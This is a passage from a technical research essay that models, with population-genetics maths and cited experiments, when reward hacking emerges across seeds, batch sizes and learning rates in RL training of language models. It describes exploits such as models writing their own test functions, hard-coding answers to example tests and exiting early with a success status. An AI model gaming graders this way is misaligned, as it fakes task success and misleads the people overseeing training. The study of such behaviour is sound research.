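One of the experiments suggests that such systematic effects are large. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints on the same stored rollouts with the same coin flips. One checkpoint came from the end of general pre-training and the other from slightly later, after 5 billion tokens of more selective data. They ran sixteen matched pairs on rollouts from each checkpoint. On the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the earlier checkpoint's accuracy changed by an average of 1.8 points in either direction, and the later checkpoint's by 13.6. On the later checkpoint's rollouts, the figures were 3.6 and 14.3. Only the difference on the earlier checkpoint's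 rollouts remained statistically significant after correction for the six planned tests. The later checkpoint also gained more on average, but the tests did not confirm that difference.

The result depends on the scoring method. Some models answer a question and then invent another, and the scorer may take a number from the invented one as the answer. When the researchers ignored everything after the first invented question, the earlier checkpoint started at 41.5 percent instead of 2.5 percent and *lost* 13 or 20 points on average, depending on the rollouts. The later checkpoint started at 14.5 percent and gained 24 or 25 points. The researchers had not validated this second scoring method, but its results make pure genetic drift a poor explanation, because drift has no preferred direction and the two checkpoints moved in opposite directions on identical data.

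The differences also make random rewards harder to use as a baseline for reward hacking. Tampering may become more common in a run with random rewards by luck, or because random updates tend to push that particular model towards it. Repeating the run with many seeds from the same checkpoint can distinguish these causes, since a systematic push shifts the average across runs, while luck spreads the runs around that average.

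## How prompts, rollouts and the Adam optimizer change the ratio

The ratio B/α is based on the assumptions that the rollouts in a batch are independent attempts at a single problem and that the trainer applies the averaged gradient unchanged. Neither assumption holds in language-model training, where a batch contains several rollouts for each of several prompts and an optimizer, usually Adam, rescales the gradient before updating the weights.

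Batch size is therefore the product of two numbers, the number of prompts P and the group size G. In the mathematics runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), each update used 48 prompts with 16 rollouts each, or 768 rollouts. Using 16 prompts with 48 rollouts each would give the same total, but the two batches may not be equally noisy.

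### Noise between prompts and within them

The gradient of a batch depends on which prompts the batch happens to contain, because different prompts push the weights in different directions. It also depends on which rollouts the policy happens to produce for those prompts. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, separated the two contributions:

variance of the batch gradient = w/(PG) + u/P.

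Here w is the variance among rollouts of the same prompt, and u is the variance among the prompts' average gradients. More rollouts per prompt shrink only the w term, since all rollouts of a prompt share that prompt's average. For a fixed total B = PG, the noise is lowest with one rollout for each of B prompts, provided the baseline doesn't depend on other rollouts of the same prompt.

Choi and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. They compared one rollout per prompt with eight rollouts per prompt on an eighth as many prompts. They computed the baselines beforehand from separate rollouts so that the baselines were equally good in both arrangements. Eight rollouts per prompt always gave the noisier gradient, and the difference was larger when the prompts came from several subject areas than when they were all mathematics.

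How much this matters depends on the size of u. *Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) measured both terms for a GRPO-style objective and found that the noise within prompts dominates, so the total number of rollouts is approximately all that matters. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reached the same conclusion by comparing training runs with 1,024 rollouts per update, split into either 128 prompts with 8 rollouts each or 64 prompts with 16, and then repeating the comparison with 2,048 rollouts. The learning curves and gradient sizes were similar within each pair. But the paper tested only groups of 8 and 16, and the u/P term would be easier to detect with groups of several hundred.

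### The same 512 rollouts, arranged in two ways

An update with 512 rollouts can use 64 prompts with 8 rollouts each or 8 prompts with 64 each. The first case is an exploit that works on every prompt, such as exiting early with a success status. We assume that the exploit has the same probability x on every prompt and always earns a reward of 1, that honest pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent across prompts, and that a single parameter θ controls the exploit on all prompts.

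The prompts' average gradients then have a variance of u = x²(1 − x)²/12, while the variance within prompts is w = x(1 − x)v, with the noise term v averaged over prompts. A batch with these variances is as noisy as

B / (1 + (G − 1)ρ), with ρ = u/(w + u),

rollouts that each have a prompt of their own. (Survey statisticians make the same correction when they interview several people per household.) The effective population is proportional to this number.

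| Exploit's probability | 64 prompts × 8 rollouts | 8 prompts × 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 511 | 504 |
| 1% | 503 | 441 |
| 10% | 419 | 171 |
| 50% | 213 | 38 |

Using more prompts gives a larger effective population, but the difference is negligible while an exploit is rare. Almost all the noise at that stage comes from whether the batch contains an exploit, which depends on the number of rollouts. The choice of prompts matters only once the exploit is common and unlikely to disappear by chance.

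The table uses each prompt's true average reward. GRPO has to estimate this average from the group, which in this example adds about 7 percent to the variance with groups of 8 and 1 percent with groups of 64. At a probability of 0.1 percent, the extra variance is enough to reverse the order.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation has a much larger effect. On a prompt where only the exploit earns a reward, a lone success has an advantage of 2.6 in a group of 8 and 7.9 in a group of 64. The larger group makes selection three times as strong and the variance nine times as large. This cuts the effective population to a ninth and the selection-to-noise ratio to a third, as tripling the learning rate would.

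Now take an exploit that works on only one prompt, perhaps because that problem's tests contain a bug, and give it a parameter that no other prompt uses. When the prompt comes up, it receives 8 rollouts in one arrangement and 64 in the other. It might seem that the group of 64 must be less noisy, but the update divides by 512 in either case, so a group of 8 also moves the policy less. Without the division by the standard deviation, one visit to the prompt changes θ with

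mean αx(1 − x)Δ/P and variance α²x(1 − x)v/(P²G).

The ratio of selection to drift is BΔ/(αv) whether a batch of B rollouts covers 8 prompts or 64. If one visit to a prompt counts as a generation, the effective population is P²G/(α²v), which is eight times as large with 64 prompts as with 8. With 64 prompts, selection per visit is an eighth as strong but visits are eight times as frequent, so the two arrangements are almost equivalent over a long run.

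In a short run, the number of prompts per update affects how many of the training prompts the trainer reaches. With 10,000 training prompts and 200 updates, a trainer using 64 prompts per update visits every prompt once or twice. With 8 per update, it reaches only 1,600 prompts, each of which gets 64 rollouts. Whether training includes a given faulty problem then depends mostly on the order of the prompts, which the seed usually also fixes.

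### What Adam does to a gradient

A plain gradient step multiplies the averaged gradient by the learning rate α. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares. At each update, it divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by α. A weight whose gradients are always near 0.001 therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are always near 10.

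Let g be the true average gradient of some weight and c the variance of the gradient from a single rollout. The average over B independent rollouts has mean g and variance c/B, so its square averages g² + c/B. If noise dominates, g² is negligible and Adam divides by √(c/B). One update then moves the weight with

mean αg√B/√c and variance α².

The ratio of the two is (g/√c) · √B/α, whereas plain gradient steps give (g/c) · B/α. Under Adam, quadrupling the batch thus doubles the selection-to-noise ratio instead of quadrupling it. (The running average of gradients spreads each gradient over several updates, but its total effect stays the same, so the accumulated mean and variance do not change.)

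For example, let g = 0.01 and c = 1. With 256 rollouts the average step is 0.16α, and with 1,024 it is 0.30α, almost double. With 10,000 rollouts, signal and noise are equally large and the average step is 0.71α. More rollouts can add at most another 0.29α, because the average step cannot exceed α.

In the language of population genetics, Adam replaces the learning rate α by α√(B/c). Putting this into the earlier formulas gives

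s = αΔ√(B/c),
N = c/(α²v),
Ns = (Δ√c/v) · √B/α.

Under Adam, the effective population no longer depends on batch size. A larger batch reduces genetic drift and leaves selection unchanged when training uses plain gradient steps. Adam instead scales up the smoother gradient from a larger batch until each step is as noisy as before, so drift stays the same and selection gets stronger. Doubling every reward no longer has an effect, because Adam divides out the factor. For the same reason, Adam cancels the part of GRPO's scaling that is common to all prompts. The differences between prompts remain, so a lone success in a group of 64 still outweighs the other prompts in its batch.

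These formulas treat c as a constant, which is reasonable if many other behaviours use the same weights and supply most of the noise. If θ were a weight that affected only the exploit, c would be about xv for a rare exploit. The average step would then be αΔ√(Bx/v), which grows with the square root of x instead of with x. A rare exploit would grow faster relative to a common one than under the ordinary gradient, but the rarer it was, the lower its selection-to-noise ratio would be. The power law for delays, which assumes a constant ratio, would no longer hold. Real networks presumably lie between these two cases.

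### The square-root rule

To keep √B/α constant, the learning rate has to grow with the square root of the batch size. A batch four times as large, with twice the learning rate, gives each update four times the mean and four times the variance. Four updates with the smaller batch add up to the same mean and variance, so the two runs are statistically alike after the same number of rollouts. *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* derived this rule from a continuous-time equation in 2022, although the rule had circulated since at least 2017.

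Li, Wang and colleagues tested it in GRPO. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, on 4,853 mathematics problems, with 8 rollouts per prompt and one update per batch. They varied the number of prompts per batch from 64 to 4,096 and scaled the learning rate by the square-root rule. The table shows how much training each run needed to score about 77 percent on two years of problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. The counts are coarse because they tested the models only at intervals.

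| Prompts per update | Learning rate (millionths) | Updates needed | Rollouts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,000 |
| 128 | 1 | 120 | 123,000 |
| 256 | 1.41 | 60 | 123,000 |
| 512 | 2 | 30 | 123,000 |
| 1,024 | 2.83 | 15 | 123,000 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 12 | 197,000 |
| 4,096 | 5.66 | 6 | 197,000 |
| 256, learning rate not raised | 1 | 100 | 205,000 |

For batch sizes from 64 to 1,024 prompts (512 to 8,192 rollouts), the learning curves approximately coincided when plotted against the total number of rollouts, but they diverged at 2,048 prompts. In a second experiment, with PPO, the curves coincided for batch sizes from 256 to 2,048 rollouts and diverged at 4,096.

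The last row is the control. If Adam's average step grows with √B, doubling the batch at a fixed learning rate should cut updates to 71 percent of the original number and raise rollouts by 41 percent. The run took 83 percent of the updates and 67 percent more rollouts, though because of the gaps between tests, the true figure for updates could be as low as 75 percent. The larger batch therefore helped slightly less than predicted.

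Other experiments also support scaling the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that, at 8,192 rollouts per update, this rule led to faster learning than a constant learning rate and avoided the instability of raising the rate in proportion to the batch. Outside reinforcement learning, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) report cases in *OpenGNS* from language and image generation where quadrupling the batch and doubling the learning rate left the noise-to-signal ratio almost unchanged throughout training.

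These findings support using the rule to preserve average progress. They are weaker evidence about the effects of chance, because average accuracy over many problems is a poor measure of genetic drift, as it was in the coin-flip experiments.

### Where larger batches stop helping

Li, Wang and colleagues also recorded the length of the gradient vector, which shows the batch size at which noise stops dominating. The squared length averages |g|² + (total variance)/B, so with noise alone the length would fall as B to the power −0.5. From 64 to 1,024 prompts, the measured exponent was −0.468. But from 2,048 to 4,096 prompts, the length fell only to 82 percent of its previous value, compared with the 71 percent expected from noise alone.

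The gradient noise scale is the batch size at which noise and signal are equally large. If the 82 percent is taken at face value, the noise scale is about 3,700 prompts, or 30,000 rollouts. That noise scale would also give an exponent of about −0.46 between 64 and 1,024 prompts, close to the measured value, so the two observations are consistent.

The noise scale is a common estimate of the critical batch size, beyond which extra rollouts bring sharply diminishing returns. In a 2018 model of training by Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of updates, so a much larger batch can at most halve the number.

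Each behaviour has its own noise scale. For a rare exploit under the ordinary gradient, it is v/(xΔ²). If the exploit appears in 0.1 percent of rollouts and Δ² = v, the noise scale is 1,000 rollouts, the batch size at which an average batch contains one exploit. A batch can therefore be large enough for behaviours the policy uses all the time but too small to show reliably that a rare exploit increases reward.

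At ordinary batch sizes most of an update is noise. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, estimate the cosine of the angle between a batch's gradient and the true one as

c₀ / √(1 + ν/B),

where ν is the noise scale and c₀ is the value for an infinitely large batch, which is 1 for an unbiased method. With a noise scale of 60,000 rollouts and a batch of 512, the cosine is at most 0.09, so the update is almost at right angles to the direction it is meant to take. Training works anyway because the errors of successive updates largely cancel and the small common component adds up.

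### Why PPO depends on the batch size

An algorithm is batch-size-invariant if a trainer can compensate for a change in batch size by adjusting other settings to keep the same progress per rollout. PPO lacks this property by default. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, traced this to the old policy in PPO's clipping rule, the one that produced the rollouts. PPO uses that policy both to correct for the rollouts coming from an earlier policy and as the reference point for limiting how fast the policy may change.

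In the second use, the speed limit applies per batch. With a limit of 1.28 times per batch, as calculated earlier, a token with a probability of 0.1 percent needs at least 26 batches to reach 50 percent, to the extent that clipping enforces the limit. That is about 13,000 rollouts with batches of 512 and 53,000 with batches of 2,048, and raising the learning rate does not reduce this minimum.

Hilton and colleagues separated the two uses of the old policy. They kept it for the correction but measured the speed limit against a moving average of recent policies, whose age, counted in data, they could hold constant. On 16 video games, they reduced the batch in steps to 1/256 of its default size while adjusting the other settings. The final score, on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible, differed by 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches. Adjusting Adam's learning rate mattered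 most, and without that adjustment, training with the smallest batches became highly unstable.

Li, Wang and colleagues did not need such a fix because they took a single step on each batch, and clipping has no effect on the first step.

### Using the same rollouts more than once

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so many trainers take several steps on each batch. If they make k passes over the same rollouts, every pass repeats the same sampling error. If chance favors an exploit in that batch, all k passes reinforce it. To a first approximation, k passes act like one step with a learning rate of kα. The mean change is k times that of a single pass, but the variance is k² times as large, whereas k fresh batches would give only k times the variance. The selection-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of k, with both plain gradient steps and Adam.

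The rollouts also go out of date as the policy changes. Bansal and colleagues model this as extra noise within prompts and find that reusing rollouts substantially raises the critical batch size. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *When to Stop Reusing* that reuse amplifies the shift in the policy and damages performance.

A trainer can instead divide the rollouts into smaller batches and use each batch once. The sampling errors are then independent, but the later batches still come from an outdated policy. *Two Clocks* (Li, Quan and colleagues, 2026) studied this set-up with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model, eight updates per set of rollouts, and square-root scaling. Sets of 512 and 1,536 rollouts made nearly the same progress per rollout, and larger sets made less. At the lowest learning rate, a run with sets of 4,096 needed 1.4 times as many rollouts to reach 15 percent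 accuracy as a run with sets of 512. At a rate ten times higher, it needed 2.3 times as many.

The critical size calculated from these figures fell from about 9,300 to 1,900 rollouts per set, although the noise scale was above 60,000. Li, Quan and colleagues attribute the loss to curvature. The square-root rule preserves the average distance travelled per rollout, but a larger batch takes fewer, longer steps, and longer steps lose more where the error surface curves. The same limit would apply to exploits, so a larger batch with a matching learning rate could delay an exploit's onset for a reason unrelated to chance.

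The same experiments provide evidence on whether noise causes training to collapse. Without clipping, runs with sets of 512 failed after about 650 updates and runs with sets of 4,096 failed after 56 to 80, but both had used between 30,000 and 50,000 rollouts. This similarity does not identify the cause, because the square-root rule preserves both the mean and the variance per rollout. The two possible causes do predict different effects of the learning rate α. The number of rollouts before failure should be proportional to 1/α if the mean change causes the collapse, and to 1/α² if accumulated noise does. Across 21 runs, the fitted exponent was about 0.7, which is evidence against noise but does not exactly match the exponent of 1 predicted for the mean change.

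When a run failed still depended partly on chance. Two runs that differed only in their random seed lost half their accuracy at different points, one after 26,000 rollouts and the other after 86,000. With clipping, runs took twice as long to fail on the small sets and four times as long on the large ones.

### Dividing a budget between prompts and rollouts

A developer with a fixed budget of rollouts has to divide it among prompts per update, rollouts per prompt (the group size) and the number of updates. Cheng and colleagues compared many divisions on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using about 120,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. The best group size rose with the budget and then levelled off. With 32 prompts per update, it levelled off at 512, although the researchers tested groups of up to 2,048. The number of prompts mattered less, as long as it stayed within a moderate range.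 When they held the total batch fixed, more prompts worked better for small budgets and more rollouts per prompt worked better for large ones.

The larger groups mainly made the model more reliable at what it could already do on easy problems, and helped it find rare successes on hard ones. A grader that accepts an exploit rewards it as a success, so a developer who enlarges the groups to solve harder problems also makes the model more likely to find exploits.

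Rollouts need not be divided equally among prompts. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Hieu Trung Nguyen, Bao Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that predicts each prompt's pass rate and allocates rollouts to minimise the variance of the gradient. Pass-or-fail rewards vary most at a pass rate of 50 percent and hardly at all near zero. A rule that followed this variance alone would give few rollouts to a prompt that the model almost never solves, so an exploit on that prompt would have fewer chances to appear.

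Wei and colleagues found that PPO generally outperformed GRPO in mathematics at small batch sizes, because PPO reduces the noise by training a second network to predict rewards. GRPO caught up at 256 to 1,024 rollouts per update, depending on how heavily PPO relied on the second network's predictions. On longer tasks, in which the model operated a computer terminal, GRPO needed 2,048 rollouts per update to catch up.

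Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO and batches of 64. With a constant learning rate, the policy collapsed immediately under every training method they tried. Raising the rate gradually and then lowering it prevented the collapse. Earlier work had found constant rates stable with large batches. These results would be expected if α was too high relative to √B, but the schedule changed the beginning of the run as well as the end, so excessive noise is only one possible explanation.

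In the same study, larger batches sometimes caused training to collapse. A medium-sized version of a method that trained only a small set of added weights worked with batches of 64 but collapsed with batches of 128 and 256, for both seeds. Kazakov and Javat went through the data only once, so the runs with larger batches also had fewer updates (337 and 168, instead of 674).

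## What the model predicts about differences between seeds

Two runs that differ only in their seed sample different rollouts, so they reinforce a rare exploit at different times. The two-option model predicts how widely the onset times vary across many such runs, and the predicted spread depends mostly on one number.

### The number K

Take an exploit that always earns its reward, and let a be its advantage, which stays roughly constant while the exploit is rare. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, each exploit in a batch raises θ by about αa/B. Since θ is the logarithm of the exploit's odds, it takes

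K = B/(αa)

sampled exploits to multiply the odds by e, or about 2.7. With K = 10, seven exploits double them.

For an exploit that never fails, K is the selection-to-noise ratio Ns from the earlier sections. It also equals BTx₀, the number of exploits that the starting policy would produce by the noise-free onset T, which came to about 51 in an earlier example.

The starting probability x₀ in this formula has to be the probability during sampling. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes the model's own distribution from the one that produces rollouts, which differ when the trainer changes the sampling temperature or excludes unlikely tokens. Deng and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which exaggerates differences in probability. If an exploit depended on a single choice between two tokens and had a probability of 0.1 percent, this temperature would reduce that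 probability to 0.005 percent. They also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability, so an exploit that begins with a token outside that set could not appear.

### Onset under the ordinary gradient

After n sampled exploits, the probability has risen to about x₀e^(n/K). An average batch contains B times that many exploits, so the average wait for the next one is e^(−n/K)/(Bx₀) updates. Each wait is shorter than the last by the factor q = e^(−1/K), and the onset is their sum:

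T = (1/(Bx₀)) · (ε₀ + qε₁ + q²ε₂ + …).

The ε's are independent random numbers from the exponential distribution with mean 1, which describes waiting for an event that is equally likely at every moment. The sum should stop when the exploit reaches half of all rollouts, but the later terms are negligible. Bertoin and Yor (2005), in *Exponential functionals of Lévy processes*, give the full distribution of such a sum. Its mean and standard deviation lead to

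mean onset = 1/(Bx₀(1 − q)),
relative spread = √((1 − q)/(1 + q)),

where the relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. When K is large, 1 − q is close to 1/K. The mean is then about 1/(αax₀) and the relative spread about 1/√(2K).

The table uses a batch of 64 and a starting probability of 0.1 percent.

| K | Mean onset (updates) | Standard deviation | Relative spread | Share of variance from the first wait |
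|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 16 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25 | 17 | 68% | 86% |
| 10 | 164 | 37 | 22% | 18% |
| 100 | 1,570 | 111 | 7% | 2% |

In the first row, a single exploit multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so onset comes as soon as one appears. The standard deviation of the onset time equals the mean, and the learning rate hardly matters because the mean is 1/(Bx₀). In the last row, onset depends on hundreds of samples, so the random variation among them mostly averages out.

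The early samples still matter most. Under the ordinary gradient, the exploit's probability grows faster as the exploit becomes more common, so without noise, half of the time to onset passes before that probability doubles. With K = 10, about seven sampled exploits determine how long that half takes.

### Onset under the natural gradient

To a first approximation, each sampled exploit under the natural gradient adds 1/K to its *probability*, whatever that probability was. The first sample therefore matters a great deal if 1/K is larger than x₀, so the product Kx₀ determines how much the onset varies. The same reasoning as before gives

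mean onset ≈ (1/(αa)) · [1/(Kx₀) + 1/(Kx₀ + 1) + 1/(Kx₀ + 2) + …],

with about K terms. The standard deviation is 1/(αa) times the square root of the sum of their squares. If Kx₀ is well above one, the mean is close to ln(1/x₀)/(αa) and the standard deviation to 1/(αa√(Kx₀)). If it is well below one, the first term dominates both, and the mean and the standard deviation are each about 1/(Bx₀).

With α = 0.1, a = 1, x₀ = 0.001 and a batch of 8, Kx₀ is 0.08, and the mean and standard deviation of the onset are both about 125 updates. A batch of 800 raises Kx₀ to 8, and the mean onset falls to about 70 updates, with a standard deviation of less than 4.

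Population geneticists have derived the same formula for a beneficial gene variant that mutation keeps reintroducing. *The pattern of genetic hitchhiking under recurrent mutation* (2008) finds that its mean time to fixation is proportional to

2 ln(2S) + 2γₑ + 1/θₘ − θₘ · Σ 1/(n(n + θₘ)),

where S is the strength of selection and θₘ the mutation rate, both scaled by population size, and γₑ is Euler's constant, 0.577. Writing out the policy's sum gives the same last two terms, with Kx₀ in place of θₘ. The logarithm and Euler's constant appear once instead of twice, because onset means reaching half of all rollouts, and the second half of a takeover takes about as long as the first.

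The spread can be checked against *Beneficial Mutation-Selection Balance and the Effect of Linkage on Positive Selection*, in which Desai and Fisher calculate that a new beneficial variant that survives its first generations takes over after about ln(Ns)/s generations, with random variation of about 1/s. Such a variant grows as if it had started with 1/s copies instead of one, because most survivors were lucky early on. In a population of N, that is a frequency of 1/(Ns). Since Ns = K and s = αa here, it is also the probability that a policy reaches after its first sampled exploit.

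The agreement with genetics is weakest when Kx₀ is small. A gene variant must still spread after it appears, which takes about ln(Ns)/s generations, whereas the exact softmax step can complete the takeover in the policy in one update, as in the earlier jump from 0.1 to 99.6 percent.

### Waiting for the first exploit and amplifying it

The standard deviation of the wait for the first exploit is 1/(Bx₀), so it halves when the batch size doubles. When K is large, the standard deviation of the total onset time falls only as 1/√B. Larger batches therefore make onset more predictable, but a larger share of the remaining variation comes from uneven amplification after the first exploit.

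Biophysicists have measured a similar process in proteins that clump into fibres. A first fibre forms by chance, then grows and breaks, and each fragment grows in turn. *Inherent variability in the kinetics of autocatalytic protein self-assembly* (Szavits-Nossan, Eden and colleagues, 2014) showed that when first fibres are slow to form, the variance of the delay is the variance from the wait for the first fibre plus the variance from growth. The standard deviation from the wait is inversely proportional to the volume of liquid. When fibres form quickly, the standard deviation of the whole delay is inversely proportional to the square root of the volume. The policy model predicts the same two relationships for batch size.

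They compared the theory with earlier measurements of insulin in 52 droplets of 10 to 300 picolitres, using rates from the original experiment instead of fitting them. The observed variation was consistent with the theory, but there were too few droplets of any one size to check the shape of the distribution. In the simulations in *Stochastic Lag Time in Nucleated Linear Self-Assembly* (2016), the time to the first nucleus was exponentially distributed at every volume, but the total delay was not.

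Early luck also leaves a recognisable pattern in the later course of a run. Morris, Maclean and Black (2023), in *Computation of random time-shift distributions for stochastic population models*, simulated epidemics that began with one infected person in a population of a million. Once infections were numerous, every epidemic followed almost the same curve, but early randomness shifted the whole curve earlier or later. The large population did not average out this shift.

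The policy model predicts the same pattern. With K well above one, only about 1 percent of the variance in onset arises after the exploit's probability has grown tenfold. From that point on, the curves of exploit share against number of updates should have nearly the same shape for different seeds and differ mainly in their horizontal position.

A falling learning rate distorts this pattern and can let a small difference in early luck determine whether a run hacks at all. In the model, progress depends on the sum of the learning rates so far, and Deng and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve after ten warm-up steps. Suppose a schedule of this kind falls to zero over 400 updates, and three runs would have reached onset after 180, 195 and 205 updates if the rate had stayed at its initial value. Under the schedule, the first run reaches onset after about 239 updates, the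 second after about 300, and the third never does.

### Setbacks and rivals

So far every exploit has succeeded. If some fail, each failure lowers the exploit's probability and lengthens all later waits. Let Δ be the exploit's average advantage while it is rare, σ₁² the variance of its reward, and K = B/(αΔ). When K is large enough for the spread to be small,

(relative spread)² ≈ (1/(2K)) · (1 + σ₁²/Δ²).

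The 1 comes from uneven sampling and σ₁²/Δ² from uneven rewards. If the exploit succeeds 80 percent of the time and honest code 40 percent, the two terms are equal, and the spread is 1.4 times what it would be without failures. If the rates are 95 and 90 percent, the reward term is 19 and the spread is 4.5 times the failure-free value. Failures also change the tail of the waiting-time distribution. According to Bertoin and Yor's survey, very long waits are exponentially rare in processes that only move up, but processes that can also move down can produce the power-law tail derived earlier.

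Some exploits may also matter more than others. In one of Deng and colleagues' two environments, the prompt displayed example tests and the grader accepted code that passed only those tests. At first, wrong programs that happened to pass were fairly common and hard-coded answers were much rarer, but hard-coding came to dominate. Their simulator estimates how strongly an exploit on one prompt raises the probability of exploits on others, and the prompts it ranked highest had produced hard-coding or similar shortcuts. If only one exploit in ten has an effect, but that effect is ten times as large, the mean onset stays the same while the effective K falls to a tenth, so the relative spread triples.

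Competition from honest solutions mainly raises the mean. In *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed REINFORCE without sampling noise, starting from a policy that rarely chooses the best option. With k options, the policy can stay near worse ones for on the order of x₀^(−(k−1)) updates. For two options this is 1/x₀, which matches the formula above. With three options and a starting probability of 0.1 percent, the delay is on the order of a million updates instead of a thousand, because the second-best option first displaces the worst one and makes the best option even rarer.

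This delay affects every seed, but seeds differ in how far the rival gets before the exploit becomes common. The formula for the spread does not include this variation. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the detour disappears if the trainer takes about 1/x₀ gradient steps before updating the policy that generates the rollouts. The rival's early gains then cannot make the best option rarer in the data.

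### What should happen when the settings change

The next table gives the predictions for plain gradient steps and an exploit that always succeeds. Both examples start with a batch of 64 and have a mean onset near 160 updates. In the first, the exploit has a starting probability of 0.1 percent and K is 10. In the second, it has a starting probability of 0.01 percent and K is 0.1, so one sample is enough.

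| Example | Change | Mean onset | Standard deviation | No onset by update 120 | No onset by update 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples needed | none | 164 | 37 | 90% | 16% |
| | B doubled | 160 | 25 | 96% | 7% |
| | α doubled | 86 | 27 | 11% | 0.1% |
| | both doubled | 82 | 18 | 3% | under 0.01% |
| One sample enough | none | 156 | 156 | 46% | 28% |
| | B doubled | 78 | 78 | 22% | 8% |
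| | α doubled | 156 | 156 | 46% | 28% |
| | both doubled | 78 | 78 | 22% | 8% |

When onset takes many samples, a larger batch narrows the distribution of onset times across seeds without moving it much. It therefore leaves more runs without hacking if training stops at update 120, before the average onset, but fewer if training stops at update 200. Doubling the learning rate halves the mean number of updates before onset. The standard deviation also falls, but by less, so it rises by about 40 percent relative to the mean.

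When one sample is enough to trigger an onset, the share of runs without an onset after T updates is e^(−BTx₀). This share depends on the batch size B but not on the learning rate, and doubling B squares it.

Scaled advantages and Adam both change these predictions. On a prompt where only the exploit earns a reward, scaling sets a to √(G − 1), while Adam in effect multiplies α by a factor proportional to √B. The next table shows the changes when K is large and a group rarely contains more than one exploit. In each cell, the first number multiplies the mean onset and the second multiplies the relative spread.

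| Doubled setting | Plain steps | Scaled advantages | Adam | Adam and scaled advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per prompt | 1; 0.71 | 0.71; 0.84 | 0.71; 0.84 | 0.5; 1 |
| Prompts per update | 1; 0.71 | 1; 0.71 | 0.71; 0.84 | 0.71; 0.84 |
| Learning rate | 0.5; 1.41 | 0.5; 1.41 | 0.5; 1.41 | 0.5; 1.41 |

The effects multiply when a trainer changes several settings at once. In the last column, which describes the usual GRPO set-up, doubling the rollouts per prompt halves the mean onset and leaves the relative spread unchanged, because the larger steps cancel the benefit of more samples. On prompts that the model often solves honestly, the exploit's scaled advantage hardly depends on the group size, so the Adam column applies instead.

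### What would refute the account

The clearest evidence against this account would be a spread between seeds that does not shrink with a larger batch when the model predicts it should. With plain steps and a fixed learning rate, a batch 16 times as large should reduce the relative spread to a quarter. With Adam, the same increase should reduce it to a half if the additional rollouts come from additional prompts. If the spread stayed the same, the seeds would have to differ in something other than sampling luck. A seed often also fixes the order of the prompts and the initial values of any newly added weights, so the test should hold both constant and vary only the sampling.

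A large spread between runs with a large K would also count against the model. Researchers can estimate K by counting the exploits sampled before the odds rise by a factor of e. If the count is near 100 and the exploit almost always succeeds, the relative spread should be about 7 percent. A measured spread of 50 percent would require exploits with very unequal effects or a cause outside the model. Curves that rise at very different speeds under the same learning-rate schedule would also be hard to explain, since early luck should only shift them in time.

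These tests need many runs. With ten seeds per setting and normally distributed onsets, chance alone can make one measured standard deviation twice the other. For plain steps, the model predicts that doubling the batch size reduces the standard deviation by 29 percent, and detecting that reduction would take about 65 seeds per setting. Comparing batch sizes that differ by a factor of 16 or more is more practical.

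## Measured onset times across seeds, rollout counts and learning rates

Deng and colleagues collected the largest set of measured onset times by training models with GRPO 325 times on LeetCode problems. The runs produced 19.3 million rollouts and took about 9,000 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 GPUs. They cover 33 recipes, each a combination of starting model, prompt order, rollouts per prompt, learning rate and other settings.

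The starting models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. In 305 runs, the model could write its own run_tests() function (see the background section). The other 20 runs used the environment with example tests in the prompt, where a rollout counted as a hack if it passed every example test but none of the hidden tests.

For the main comparison, Deng and colleagues trained the larger model ten times on each of eight recipes, changing only the seed. Each recipe fixes the prompt order, so its ten runs saw the same prompts at the same updates. Prompt order therefore cannot explain why some of those ten runs started hacking earlier than others.

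### How widely onset varies within a recipe

A table of prediction errors gives an indirect measure of this variation. Deng and colleagues randomly split the ten runs of each recipe in half 100 times, each time using the median onset of one half to predict the median of the other. If onsets are normally distributed, the average error is about 0.6 times the relative spread, or slightly more when the spread is large. The last column of the table gives the spread estimated from this rule, rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

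| Recipe | Error of simulator | Error of five real runs | Implied relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, version 1 | 13% | 17% | 25% |
| Random order, version 2 | 14% | 28% | 45% |
| Easy prompts first | 10% | 9% | 15% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 8% | 27% | 40% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18% | 45% | 65% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19% | 40% | 60% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8% | 22% | 35% |
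| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% | none |

The implied spreads are rough, because one or two very late runs among ten can greatly change the errors, but most are still far above the 7 percent that the two-option model predicts for K = 100, where it takes about a hundred sampled exploits to multiply the odds by e. A spread of 40 percent corresponds to K ≈ 3.

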